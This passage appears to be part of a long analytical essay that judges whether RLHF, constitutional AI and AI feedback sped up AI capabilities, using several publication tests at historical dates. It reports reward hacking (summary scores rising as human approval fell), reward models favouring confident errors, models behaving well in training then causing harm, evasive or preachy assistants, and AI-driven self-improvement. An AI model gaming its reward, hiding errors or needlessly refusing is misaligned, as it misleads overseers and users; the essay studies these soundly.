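Christiano's low estimates relied partly on the importance of computing power. If progress comes mainly from spending more on larger models, a small group with new ideas can't change its speed much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

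One can redo Christiano's estimate on that basis. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With 10% more labour and the same computing power, software progress is 1.1^0.55 times as fast, or about 5.4% faster. Even if all progress came from software, this speedup would be less than twice Christiano's 3%. His figures imply that safety researchers contribute less than a third as much as the same number of capabilities researchers. If that still holds, their effect rises from under 1% to under 1.8%, so his estimate for an average safety researcher holds up fairly well.

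The effect is larger if extra spending on computing follows the extra work. The two exponents add up to one, so increasing both inputs by 10% speeds up software progress by 10%. An alignment technique can therefore accelerate AI more through the investment it attracts than through the idea itself, which supports Habryka's emphasis on ChatGPT's effect on investors.

"Algorithmic progress" also covers much more than clever ideas. In *AI software progress*, the research group Epoch AI includes better data and training techniques if they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. They took one public dataset and one published recipe for building and training a model from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models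 on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

If larger models behave the same way, much of the algorithmic progress in pretraining came from collecting and filtering text rather than from the kind of discovery an alignment team is likely to make by accident. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. They also think the newer recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

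The same problem affects any attempt to divide the credit between ideas and computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that trains bigger models on faster chips while using the same percentage of the chips' theoretical speed as it did last year. From outside, all its progress seems to come from computing power, although its engineers may have needed many new ideas just to keep that percentage from falling. Davidson's network design is similarly hard to credit, since most of its benefit appears only after somebody pays for a much larger run. For the net-benefit test, it is better to ask how long progress would have been delayed without a particular project, which doesn't require dividing the credit.

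An average can also be a poor guide to a particular project. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and the leading laboratories began using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models also used a lot of computing power, so the training method doesn't account for all of the acceleration. Still, if one change in training can nearly double the pace, a few projects may cause most of the acceleration while hundreds of others cause almost none. Christiano's figure of under 1% would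 then be correct for the field as a whole but far too low for those few projects.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training, would be a poor way to find that project. Kaplan explains that it doesn't depend on the later stage in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and be a helpful assistant. RLHF and constitutional AI both belong to that stage, so a judge who measured acceleration by pretraining loss would see no direct effect from either, even if they greatly changed the finished model.

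Another reason to revise the 2023 estimates is that AI now does a good deal of AI research. Guest and colleagues already included this among the ways that usefulness speeds up capabilities, but the effect was small then. Tadepalli reports that METR's recent study of Anthropic attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research to AI itself. He argues for less than 50%, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power to supply its faster researchers. The effect could be substantial even at his lower figure, and any alignment method that makes a model a better research assistant now adds to it directly, without first having to attract customers or investors.

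Speeding up individual tasks speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one part of the labour and labour is just one input to progress. Christiano made a similar adjustment when he estimated that 10% more researchers would produce 3% more progress.

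Outsiders can't check the most important of these numbers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redaction is a reasonable precaution against the harm the net-benefit test is supposed to weigh, but it means researchers outside the company have to guess the size of that harm, much as Christiano and Habryka did in 2023.

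## RLHF judged before its adoption

Much of the evidence about acceleration inside today's AI companies is secret, but the developers of RLHF published theirs as they worked. A judge can therefore apply the tests to the papers available at three dates. Researchers used RLHF to train simulated robots in June 2017 and to improve a language model's summaries in September 2020, and OpenAI put it into a commercial product in early 2022.

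### June 2017: robots and Atari games

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to supply the reward. A video game has a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg. A rough formula may let the robot score highly without doing what its designer wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices instead. Their method has three parts:

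1. The agent (the system in training) acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give more reward to the kind of behaviour the person picks.

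The three parts run at the same time, so the person keeps judging the agent's current behavior. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

The predictor treats each choice as a matter of probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

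Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards for clips 1 and 2. If they are 5 and 4, the person should pick clip 1 about 73% of the time. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person picks at random, which lowers this to 71%. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

The main obstacle to RLHF was the amount of human attention it needs, because agents learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of that experience. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program generated using the true reward, they did slightly better than those agents, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success.

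The agents did less well on the seven Atari games. Even when a program made the comparisons instead of people, they never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout or Space Invaders, though they came close on Pong. With 5,500 human comparisons, they failed to pass the first level of Q*bert. But on the driving game Enduro they beat the ordinary algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and an agent trying random moves seldom overtakes one. The same method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

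The measured-differential test requires a safety score and a capability score, but the only scores in the paper are the true rewards on each task. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave reward in Atari games as an example of a measure that rises with general capabilities, so a judge should count these rewards as capability scores. The new method mostly didn't earn higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning. On that comparison, it passes even the minimal-externalities rule, apart from a few results such as Enduro.

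But ordinary reinforcement learning can't be the baseline for backflips, because it has no reward to learn from. Compared with an agent that can't learn the task, the method adds a new ability and so fails the strict rule. This second baseline seems more appropriate, since the researchers wrote that human feedback is meant to solve tasks that have no reward function. They used the true reward only to check that the method worked. Neither baseline gives a ratio of safety to capability, because the evidence for safety was a set of videos in which the agent did what people had asked.

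Anthropic's list of alignment capabilities research includes RLHF by name, but a judge sorting by aim in 2017 had no such list and would have found two aims in the paper. The researchers worried that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values, and they also wanted to "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Anthropic counts improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research, and whether the paper contains one depends on what the algorithm includes. If it includes only the part that updates the agent, the paper falls under alignment capabilities, because that part was standard and used nearly standard settings. If it also includes the reward, the paper falls under capabilities. By the researchers' estimate, their reward predictor reduced the need for human interaction about a thousandfold, which made reinforcement learning practical for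 tasks it couldn't handle before.

Judges applying MIRI's default could also have reached two answers. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore took little interest in the idea's deeper problems. A secret demonstration wouldn't have changed their minds, so publication had a specific expected safety benefit, as MIRI's wording requires. However, Soares presumed that insights near alignment are relevant to capabilities until somebody proves them harmless. The experiments didn't prove that RLHF was harmless, and the researchers hoped for practical applications. A judge who followed Soares's reasoning would have kept the paper private.

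Christiano's account is also the best available case for the work under the net-benefit test. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their expected consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find consequences hard to judge, and because a system might behave well in training and then do serious harm before anyone could correct it. His proposed remedies included iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to split a hard question into easier ones. These remedies build on RLHF, so he wanted to get RLHF working first.

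He considered using only artificial feedback, which would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. It probably was, both to alignment researchers and to others.

As for capabilities, simulated robots and old video games had little commercial value. But Christiano already planned a version for language models and hoped to finish it in the first half of 2018. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Someone judging the project inside OpenAI would therefore have known that it was aimed at language models and that the method didn't yet work well on them. Even with language models included, the expected acceleration was small, and the safety plan was fairly specific, so the project passes. The main reason for doubt is that Christiano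 wrote this account after ChatGPT, in answer to critics. The 2017 paper confirms that he and his co-authors were worried about misalignment, but it contains no estimate of how much the work would advance capabilities.

### September 2020: summaries

Moving to language took longer than Christiano had planned. A team under Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, finished a first project in 2019. The hired labellers liked the summaries its models wrote, but the researchers often didn't. Christiano then took over the team, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported a much better result.

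They started with models built like GPT-3 and trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. The models then produced new summaries, labellers picked the better one in each pair, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score highly with the reward model. To keep it from drifting into strange text that the reward model had never seen, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

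reward = *r* − β × log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a summary, and *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities that the language model would write that summary before and after reinforcement learning. A summary that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3β of its reward. A larger β keeps the language model closer to its original probabilities.

The team instructed the labellers in detail and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People preferred summaries written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

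Some of the improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the difference between the models trained on feedback and those trained by imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. With length controlled for, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to those by Reddit users about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as one trained on them, though it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

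The labellers worked for thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days). Few university groups could have paid for this, but a large company easily could have.

The measured-differential verdict depends on whether summary quality is a safety metric or a capability. Stiennon and colleagues regarded a bad summary as a small case of misalignment, because imitation had taught the model to copy human text, including careless summaries, when its users wanted good ones. If quality is a safety metric, the result is excellent. Summary quality rose with the size of the imitation models, and the small feedback model scored far above that trend. But a judge who treats summarising as an ordinary language task will read the same 61% as a capability gain larger than that from a tenfold increase in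 size, with no separate safety score to compare it with.

Labellers also rated each summary on several qualities, which could help separate gains in safety from gains in competence. Accuracy, in the sense of not making things up, looks more like safety, and coverage of the important points looks more like competence. Feedback improved both, but especially coverage, so this comparison counts against the method. None of these interpretations establishes the effect on general capabilities, because the researchers tested the models only on summaries.

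The same ambiguity affects the sorting by aim. A judge could describe the project's immediate aim as writing better summaries, which would make it capabilities research. The researchers described it as training language models on objectives closer to the behaviour people want, with summaries as a convenient example, which would make it alignment capabilities. The paper also contains some alignment science. When the team pushed a model too hard towards high scores from the reward model, people liked its summaries less, and eventually the scores rose as human approval fell. OpenAI could have published that warning and withheld the training recipe, though other researchers would then have had trouble checking the result.

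MIRI had announced its nondisclosure default two years earlier. The case for secrecy under that default was stronger than in 2017, because Stiennon and colleagues called their techniques generic and suggested using them for dialogue, translation, question answering, speech and music. They also said that publishing would have the benefit of making other researchers pay closer attention to the behaviour their training produces. So MIRI's wording, read literally, again allows release, but the presumption of danger forbids it.

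A judge at this date also has to decide how much was left to withhold. The basic method had been public for three years. The recipe and the news that it worked so well on language were new, and the news was probably more interesting to a company. OpenAI also released more than 64,000 human comparisons and the code for running the smaller models. The MIRI rule leaves open whether to judge these items separately.

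Under the net-benefit test, acceleration was no longer a remote possibility. Christiano wrote that this project polished the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some of the team then began applying it to products. The paper's discussion of possible harms covers manipulation, hateful text and lost jobs, but not faster AI progress. In the project's favour, the team was starting the work for which Christiano had originally wanted RLHF, studying tasks in which people need AI assistance to judge the answer, such as summarising whole books.

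The value of an early start depended on when the more ambitious methods would begin to work. Christiano expected interesting results from debate and similar methods on models of roughly the size he had, but later concluded that they needed models about 100 times as large. The argument he finds most compelling against his own impact is that he could have worked on something else until other people built RLHF. A judge in 2020 couldn't have known that his estimate of the required model size was wrong. Given Christiano's expectations at the time, the project still passes, but by less than in 2017, and a judge who doubted those expectations could reasonably have rejected it.

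### Early 2022: two assistants

For InstructGPT, OpenAI moved from one task to almost anything its customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the training in March, two months after the model became the default in OpenAI's paid service. About 40 contractors wrote good answers or ranked the models' answers:

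1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Four answers make 6 pairs to compare, and nine make 36.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the imitation model to score highly with the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model whose training had stopped after the imitation step. The final imitation and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training.

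The safety results were more mixed. When a task required InstructGPT to stick to a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but no less when they didn't. When they asked for toxic text, it wrote much more than GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3. In most cases it followed harmful instructions, because the contractors had put helpfulness first during training.

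Plain RLHF also carried an alignment tax, as the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text. The resulting model surpassed GPT-3 on one common-sense test but still trailed it on two reading tests and on translation.

In April, Anthropic published its own version, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). People chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so that training could teach the model to avoid such replies. The researchers gathered about 118,000 comparisons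 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For some of the helpfulness data, they retrained the models roughly every week and collected new comparisons on the improved versions.

They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made the small models worse at a wide range of tests, but the two largest improved on almost all of them when they had to answer without seeing examples, and stayed about the same when they saw a few. RLHF also made small models worse at programming and large ones better, although the feedback contained hardly any code. The gains were modest, and putting some worked examples in the prompt helped a coding model without RLHF slightly more.

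RLHF passes the minimal-externalities rule with models below about 10 billion parameters, because it lowers their general capabilities, but it fails with 52 billion, so a cheap pilot on small models would have been misleading. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A judge deciding for OpenAI in January couldn't have used Anthropic's figures, but anyone deciding in April whether to continue such work could.

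Whether InstructGPT passes the strict rule depends on what counts as a capability. In OpenAI's figures, it gained almost nothing and lost a little on the public tests, while it made things up half as often, so it passes by that measure. It fails badly by the X-Risk Sheet's list of general goals, which includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, because it improved greatly at both. It could still pass the looser standard if the drop in made-up facts was larger than the trend predicts. A judge would need that trend before deciding, because a larger GPT-3 might also have made up fewer facts.

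Sorted by aim, both projects belong under alignment capabilities, as the 2017 paper did on a narrow reading. The verdict is the same in 2022 as in 2017 because the researchers' aim hadn't changed, though the evidence about side effects had changed a great deal. A stricter judge could still object that helpfulness is a capability. Anthropic's researchers came close to agreeing when they wrote that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability".

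MIRI's default doesn't cover the decision to put a model into a product. Applied to the papers, it has the same divided result as before, but with stronger reasons for secrecy. Ouyang and colleagues published the finding that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. Anthropic's researchers argued for the opposite default, that laboratories should share alignment data openly. They agreed that language models can do harm, but wrote that this concern did not seem to apply to alignment data. Their argument addresses privacy and commercial secrecy, but not the possibility that a competitor could use the same data to build a better assistant sooner.

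That possibility matters for the net-benefit test. By January 2022 OpenAI knew that the method was cheap, that customers liked it and that it could make a small model more attractive than a huge one. This would not necessarily slow the race to build larger models. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks, but a company that earns more from its present model can afford to do both.

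The expected safety gain had also become more concrete. OpenAI could now watch an alignment technique succeed and fail with real customers, and the technique's low alignment tax made other developers more likely to adopt it. Critics worried that RLHF would hide problems by removing only the behaviour that looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies that didn't use it would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

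The April paper contains an example of what the critics feared. It compares two replies to a request to explain American presidential elections. One is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a detailed explanation with several errors. Anthropic's reward model scored the explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues warned that human feedback stops correcting a model once its errors are too subtle for people to notice. This limits the safety gain from plain RLHF, but it also gave researchers a clear problem to work on, which was one of Christiano's reasons for building the method.

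Christiano also argued, after ChatGPT's release, that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF commercially. If so, RLHF itself caused little acceleration. Its safety benefit was also smaller, because a model trained by imitation would presumably have improved in many of the same ways. The 73% preference for the full method over imitation suggests a larger difference in quality, though it doesn't measure sales.

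At this date, whether a judge approved InstructGPT would have depended on how harmful they considered the acceleration of AI capabilities. Any judge could have expected other companies to copy the method, but had no good way to predict that a free chatbot would have 100 million users a year later.

### A verdict from May 2022

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside assessed this kind of research in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts they wrote in May 2022. That was about four months after InstructGPT became OpenAI's default and six months before ChatGPT's release. They asked whether safety research has capability externalities and concluded that modelling people's preferences about tasks often does.

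Their main reason was that "humans prefer smarter models", especially when people rate how useful a model is. They thought data about lasting human values would contain less information about how to do general tasks than such ratings do. Comparisons of summaries, for example, contain information about how to write a good summary. Companies had long collected similar judgements to improve translation, advertising and search.

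Hendrycks and Woodside supported this verdict with an argument but no measurements, contrary to their own advice. The measurements available by then only partly fit the argument. People preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so they evidently cared whether a model did what they asked and not only how smart it was. Even if people do prefer smarter models, training on their preferences doesn't necessarily make a model smarter. After such training, Anthropic's large models improved modestly on general tests, while OpenAI's at first got worse.

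The verdict was right about helpfulness and following instructions, which Hendrycks and Woodside counted as general capabilities. However, OpenAI had published strong evidence of both improvements two months earlier, so the verdict partly described known results. They didn't predict a popular consumer product or the investment that followed it. They had used the test to predict that RLHF would have side effects, but had given little weight to investment, which later became Hendrycks's main example of a harmful externality.

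The word "often" also left room for judgement. Anthropic had kept its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separate, and the argument about smarter models applies much better to helpfulness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Someone following the verdict might therefore have released the harmlessness data and held back the helpfulness data. Anthropic instead released the helpfulness data first and promised to release the harmlessness data later.

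The argument would also have worked in 2017, without the later numbers. People comparing clips of an Atari game pick the ones in which the agent plays better, so a judge could have predicted that training on their choices would make agents better at whatever task people judged. But the same reasoning applies to debate, which also trains models on people's judgements and has had a much smaller effect. A judge who relied on this reasoning would have been right about RLHF but couldn't have predicted the difference between the two techniques.

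## Constitutional AI judged before its adoption

The argument that people prefer smarter models applies less directly to constitutional AI, because a model makes many of the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described the technique on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is the decision date for publishing it. When Anthropic decided to start the project, it had much less evidence, mainly its own RLHF results from earlier that year.

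The researchers gave four reasons for the work. They wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, an assistant that explains its refusals instead of dodging the question, and training goals that people could read. They also wanted to be able to change those goals faster, since a team that changes its goals under RLHF has to wait for people to label new data.

### How the training works

The first stage started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. The researchers gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, then to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against hacking. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, basing the instructions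 in each round on one of 16 principles drawn at random. They then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism and went straight to the rewrite. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

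In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, one of another 16 principles, and the two answers, marked A and B. The researchers look at the probability it gives each letter as its reply and turn these into a label:

P(A is better) = *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B)

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, the label is 75% for A. A preference model learns from these labels, and the rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

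In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made it almost certain of every choice, and assistants trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities in those labels to between 40% and 60%.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and human labels

Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants by chatting with two models at once and picking the better answer at each turn. The researchers converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. At the same level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also almost never evasive. With too much training, though, they became preachy or told users they were "valid, valued,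 and cared for".

The comparison wasn't quite fair to human feedback. When comparing the models, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF models had been trained on earlier human labels, from a period when workers tended to reward evasion. So part of the constitutional models' advantage may come from better instructions, which human labelers could also have followed.

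The technique also needed more human labels than its reputation suggests. The abstract correctly says that no human labels identified harmful outputs, but people supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The feedback model supplied the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, about 57% of the total. People also wrote some of the harmful prompts and provided the feedback used to make the starting model helpful. Bai and colleagues expected that models could also be trained to be helpful without human feedback, but left that for later work.

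That expectation is a good reason to judge the technique as two inventions. One is the set of principles, which describe the harmless behaviour Anthropic wanted. The other is AI feedback, which means getting training labels from a model instead of from people. The principles can't train a model without some way of applying them, but AI feedback works just as well with an instruction unrelated to harm. To train a model to program better, a team could ask the feedback model which of two programs is more likely to run.

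### Verdicts on the principles

The harmlessness principles are an easy case for most of the tests. Under MIRI's default, publishing them has a specific safety benefit, because outsiders can read 16 sentences and object to them, whereas nobody can summarise tens of thousands of private labels. It is hard to see how a competitor would build a more capable model from a request for less toxic answers. Soares's presumption of danger "until proven harmless" would still apply, but on its face the list seems about as close to harmless as interval arithmetic.

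Sorting by aim gives the same result. So does the net-benefit test, even for a judge who weighs acceleration heavily, though the judge should count some acceleration from the method's commercial appeal. An assistant that explains why it won't help is a better product than one that keeps replying that it can't answer, and ChatGPT's popularity had just shown that there was demand for such products.

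The principles also fit Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to train on lasting human values, though only loosely. Several principles favor what a wise or ethical person would say, but others favor politeness or suitability for children, and a few favor helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

Constitutional AI passes the measured-differential test only provisionally. The X-Risk Sheet lists helpfulness among its general goals, so helpfulness scores can serve as a measure of capabilities. Each round of revision lowered a preference model's rating of how helpful the answers were, and the finished assistants were a little less helpful. By this measure, the method reduced capabilities instead of advancing them. The pass is provisional because a drop in helpfulness in conversations isn't evidence about the method's effect on reasoning or programming.

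### Verdicts on AI feedback

The measured-differential test could not be applied to AI feedback in December 2022, because the constitutional AI paper contains no measurement of general capabilities. Besides the Elo scores, the researchers measured how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 4, how well models could pick the better of two answers, and whether the feedback model's probabilities were calibrated. Anthropic could have tested general capabilities too, since it had done so for its April paper on RLHF. Readers of the December paper could not tell whether constitutional AI brought large models the same modest gains as RLHF.

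Those tests wouldn't have been enough, however, because AI feedback mainly changes the cost of training a model. Two assistants could get identical scores even if one needed far fewer human labels. A useful experiment would have trained one model on human labels for helpfulness and another on AI labels, then compared their abilities and costs. The X-Risk Sheet does better here than the benchmarks, since its list of general goals includes efficiency and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). An honest researcher would have had to tick the recursive self-improvement box, because the Constitutional AI abstract refers to training a harmless assistant "through self-improvement".

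MIRI's rule can be read as allowing or opposing publication, as it could for RLHF. Publishing had a specific safety benefit, because if AI systems come to do work that people can't check, somebody has to find out whether other AI systems can check it. The rule's wording alone therefore allows release. But Bai and colleagues called their methods "very general" and suggested using them to change a model's style or personality, so a judge who followed Soares's presumption would have kept AI feedback private.

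Keeping the method private would have been difficult without keeping the whole project private. The central idea is to ask a model which answer is better, and a competitor who learned only that Anthropic had trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm could probably have guessed the rest. Other groups were also close. The paper cites earlier work on models that criticise their own answers, and describes some of it as very similar to the method's first stage. Publishing the principles while withholding the labelling procedure is therefore less attractive than it sounds.

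The net-benefit test depends on how much the early publication mattered. The researchers said that AI supervision might work only if the supervisor's ability keeps up with that of the system it supervises and the supervisor itself remains aligned. Neither condition was certain, so the expected benefit has to be discounted. They also listed two possible harms. The method makes it easier to train models for bad purposes and to deploy models that people have hardly observed. They didn't list faster AI progress as a harm, although they said that the method lowers the barrier to experimentation and could "fully automate the process" of collecting fresh feedback as a model improves.

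From those statements, a judge could have predicted some acceleration. Because similar work was already public, the paper would probably bring both the benefit and the harm forward by months rather than years. Someone who, like Christiano, expected little harm from acceleration would have approved publication, but someone who thought automated AI research was the main danger could reasonably have refused, since the paper's method was an early instance of it.

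### One technique in two places

Judged by its aim, AI feedback belongs under alignment capabilities along with the principles, and Anthropic put constitutional AI there in its *Core views* three months later. But earlier in the same document, Anthropic warns that feedback loops could make the transition to much more powerful systems "especially swift". It sees the beginnings of such a loop in code models that make AI researchers more productive and in constitutional AI, which reduces Anthropic's dependence on human feedback.

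The two passages don't contradict each other, because the category is based on what researchers were trying to do and the remark is about an effect of their work. The category becomes a problem when it guides decisions about publication. Anthropic keeps most of its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress, yet it said that one of its published alignment techniques may do so. The internal review that Olah described may have considered and accepted this risk, but there is no public record of that.

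The remark came too late to count in a verdict dated December 2022, although its basis was already in the paper. It would have been irrelevant anyway to a judge who classified research by its aim. Even if Anthropic had known everything about the feedback loop in advance, the project would still have been alignment capabilities research.

A stricter judge might object that one of the project's four stated aims was to shorten the time between experiments. Anthropic counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, and faster training cycles are a kind of efficiency. This judge would put the principles and the AI feedback in different categories, which seems closer to the truth. But that requires splitting the project into parts and giving weight to its least prominent aim, and another careful judge could easily decline to do so.

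### How AI feedback spread

Nine months later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) published the missing experiment on helpfulness in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They pointed out that the constitutional AI paper hadn't directly compared human with AI feedback. They trained models with each kind of feedback on the same tasks and asked people to judge the results against those of a model trained with neither.

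| Task | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people liked the models equally. The researchers estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. They found no gain from combining human and AI feedback.

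The labelling model was much larger than the models it trained, so it may have just been passing on its own abilities. Lee and colleagues checked this with a labeller of the same size, and people still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, they had a model score its own answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate preference model. People preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time. They call this strict self-improvement, but the improvement was in how much people liked the answers, and they didn't test general capabilities either.

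The practice then spread beyond harmlessness. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on its answers to open-ended questions. The model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two answers. Taking a majority vote over six attempts raised the score to 89.6, slightly above the best scores the report gives for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents AI feedback as an option wherever human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent.

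In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he keeps up to date, Lambert calls AI feedback a default method and credits constitutional AI with starting the field. He puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at about a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent, so the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would cost at least $183,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. The difference would matter to a university group but hardly to a leading laboratory, and Lambert thinks the low price opened this research to many people who couldn't previously afford it. In *Lecture 7*, he also connects the speed of collecting synthetic data (data that models generate) with today's arguments about recursive self-improvement.

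One paper did not cause all of this. Lambert says that synthetic data worked well in this kind of training only once models as strong as GPT-4 existed, and by then asking a model to grade answers was a fairly obvious step. A judge in 2022 could have foreseen this, because Bai and colleagues had plotted how well models of different sizes picked the better answer in 438 test pairs. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than theirs would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

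AI feedback has not replaced people either. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased in ways that can affect a model systematically. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic wrote of reduced dependence on human feedback, which has proved more accurate than a prediction of independence would have.

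The constitution itself has spread less than the AI-made comparisons, which Lambert says are what constitutional AI is mainly known for. Lambert also notes that few extensions of the technique have documented clear improvements. This supports judging the two parts separately. But since late 2024, developers have also been training models with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for grading the answer to a particular prompt. For a physics question, a rubric might require the answer to state that total energy stays the same. According to Lambert, rubrics have produced meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality, in areas where no program can check the answer. Rubrics closely resemble the principles in a constitution, but they are used to grade competence instead of harmlessness. A judge who approved Anthropic's 16 sentences in 2022 as unlikely to advance capabilities would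 have been right about those sentences, but could easily have missed how useful it would be to grade answers by written rules.

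## Process supervision judged before its adoption

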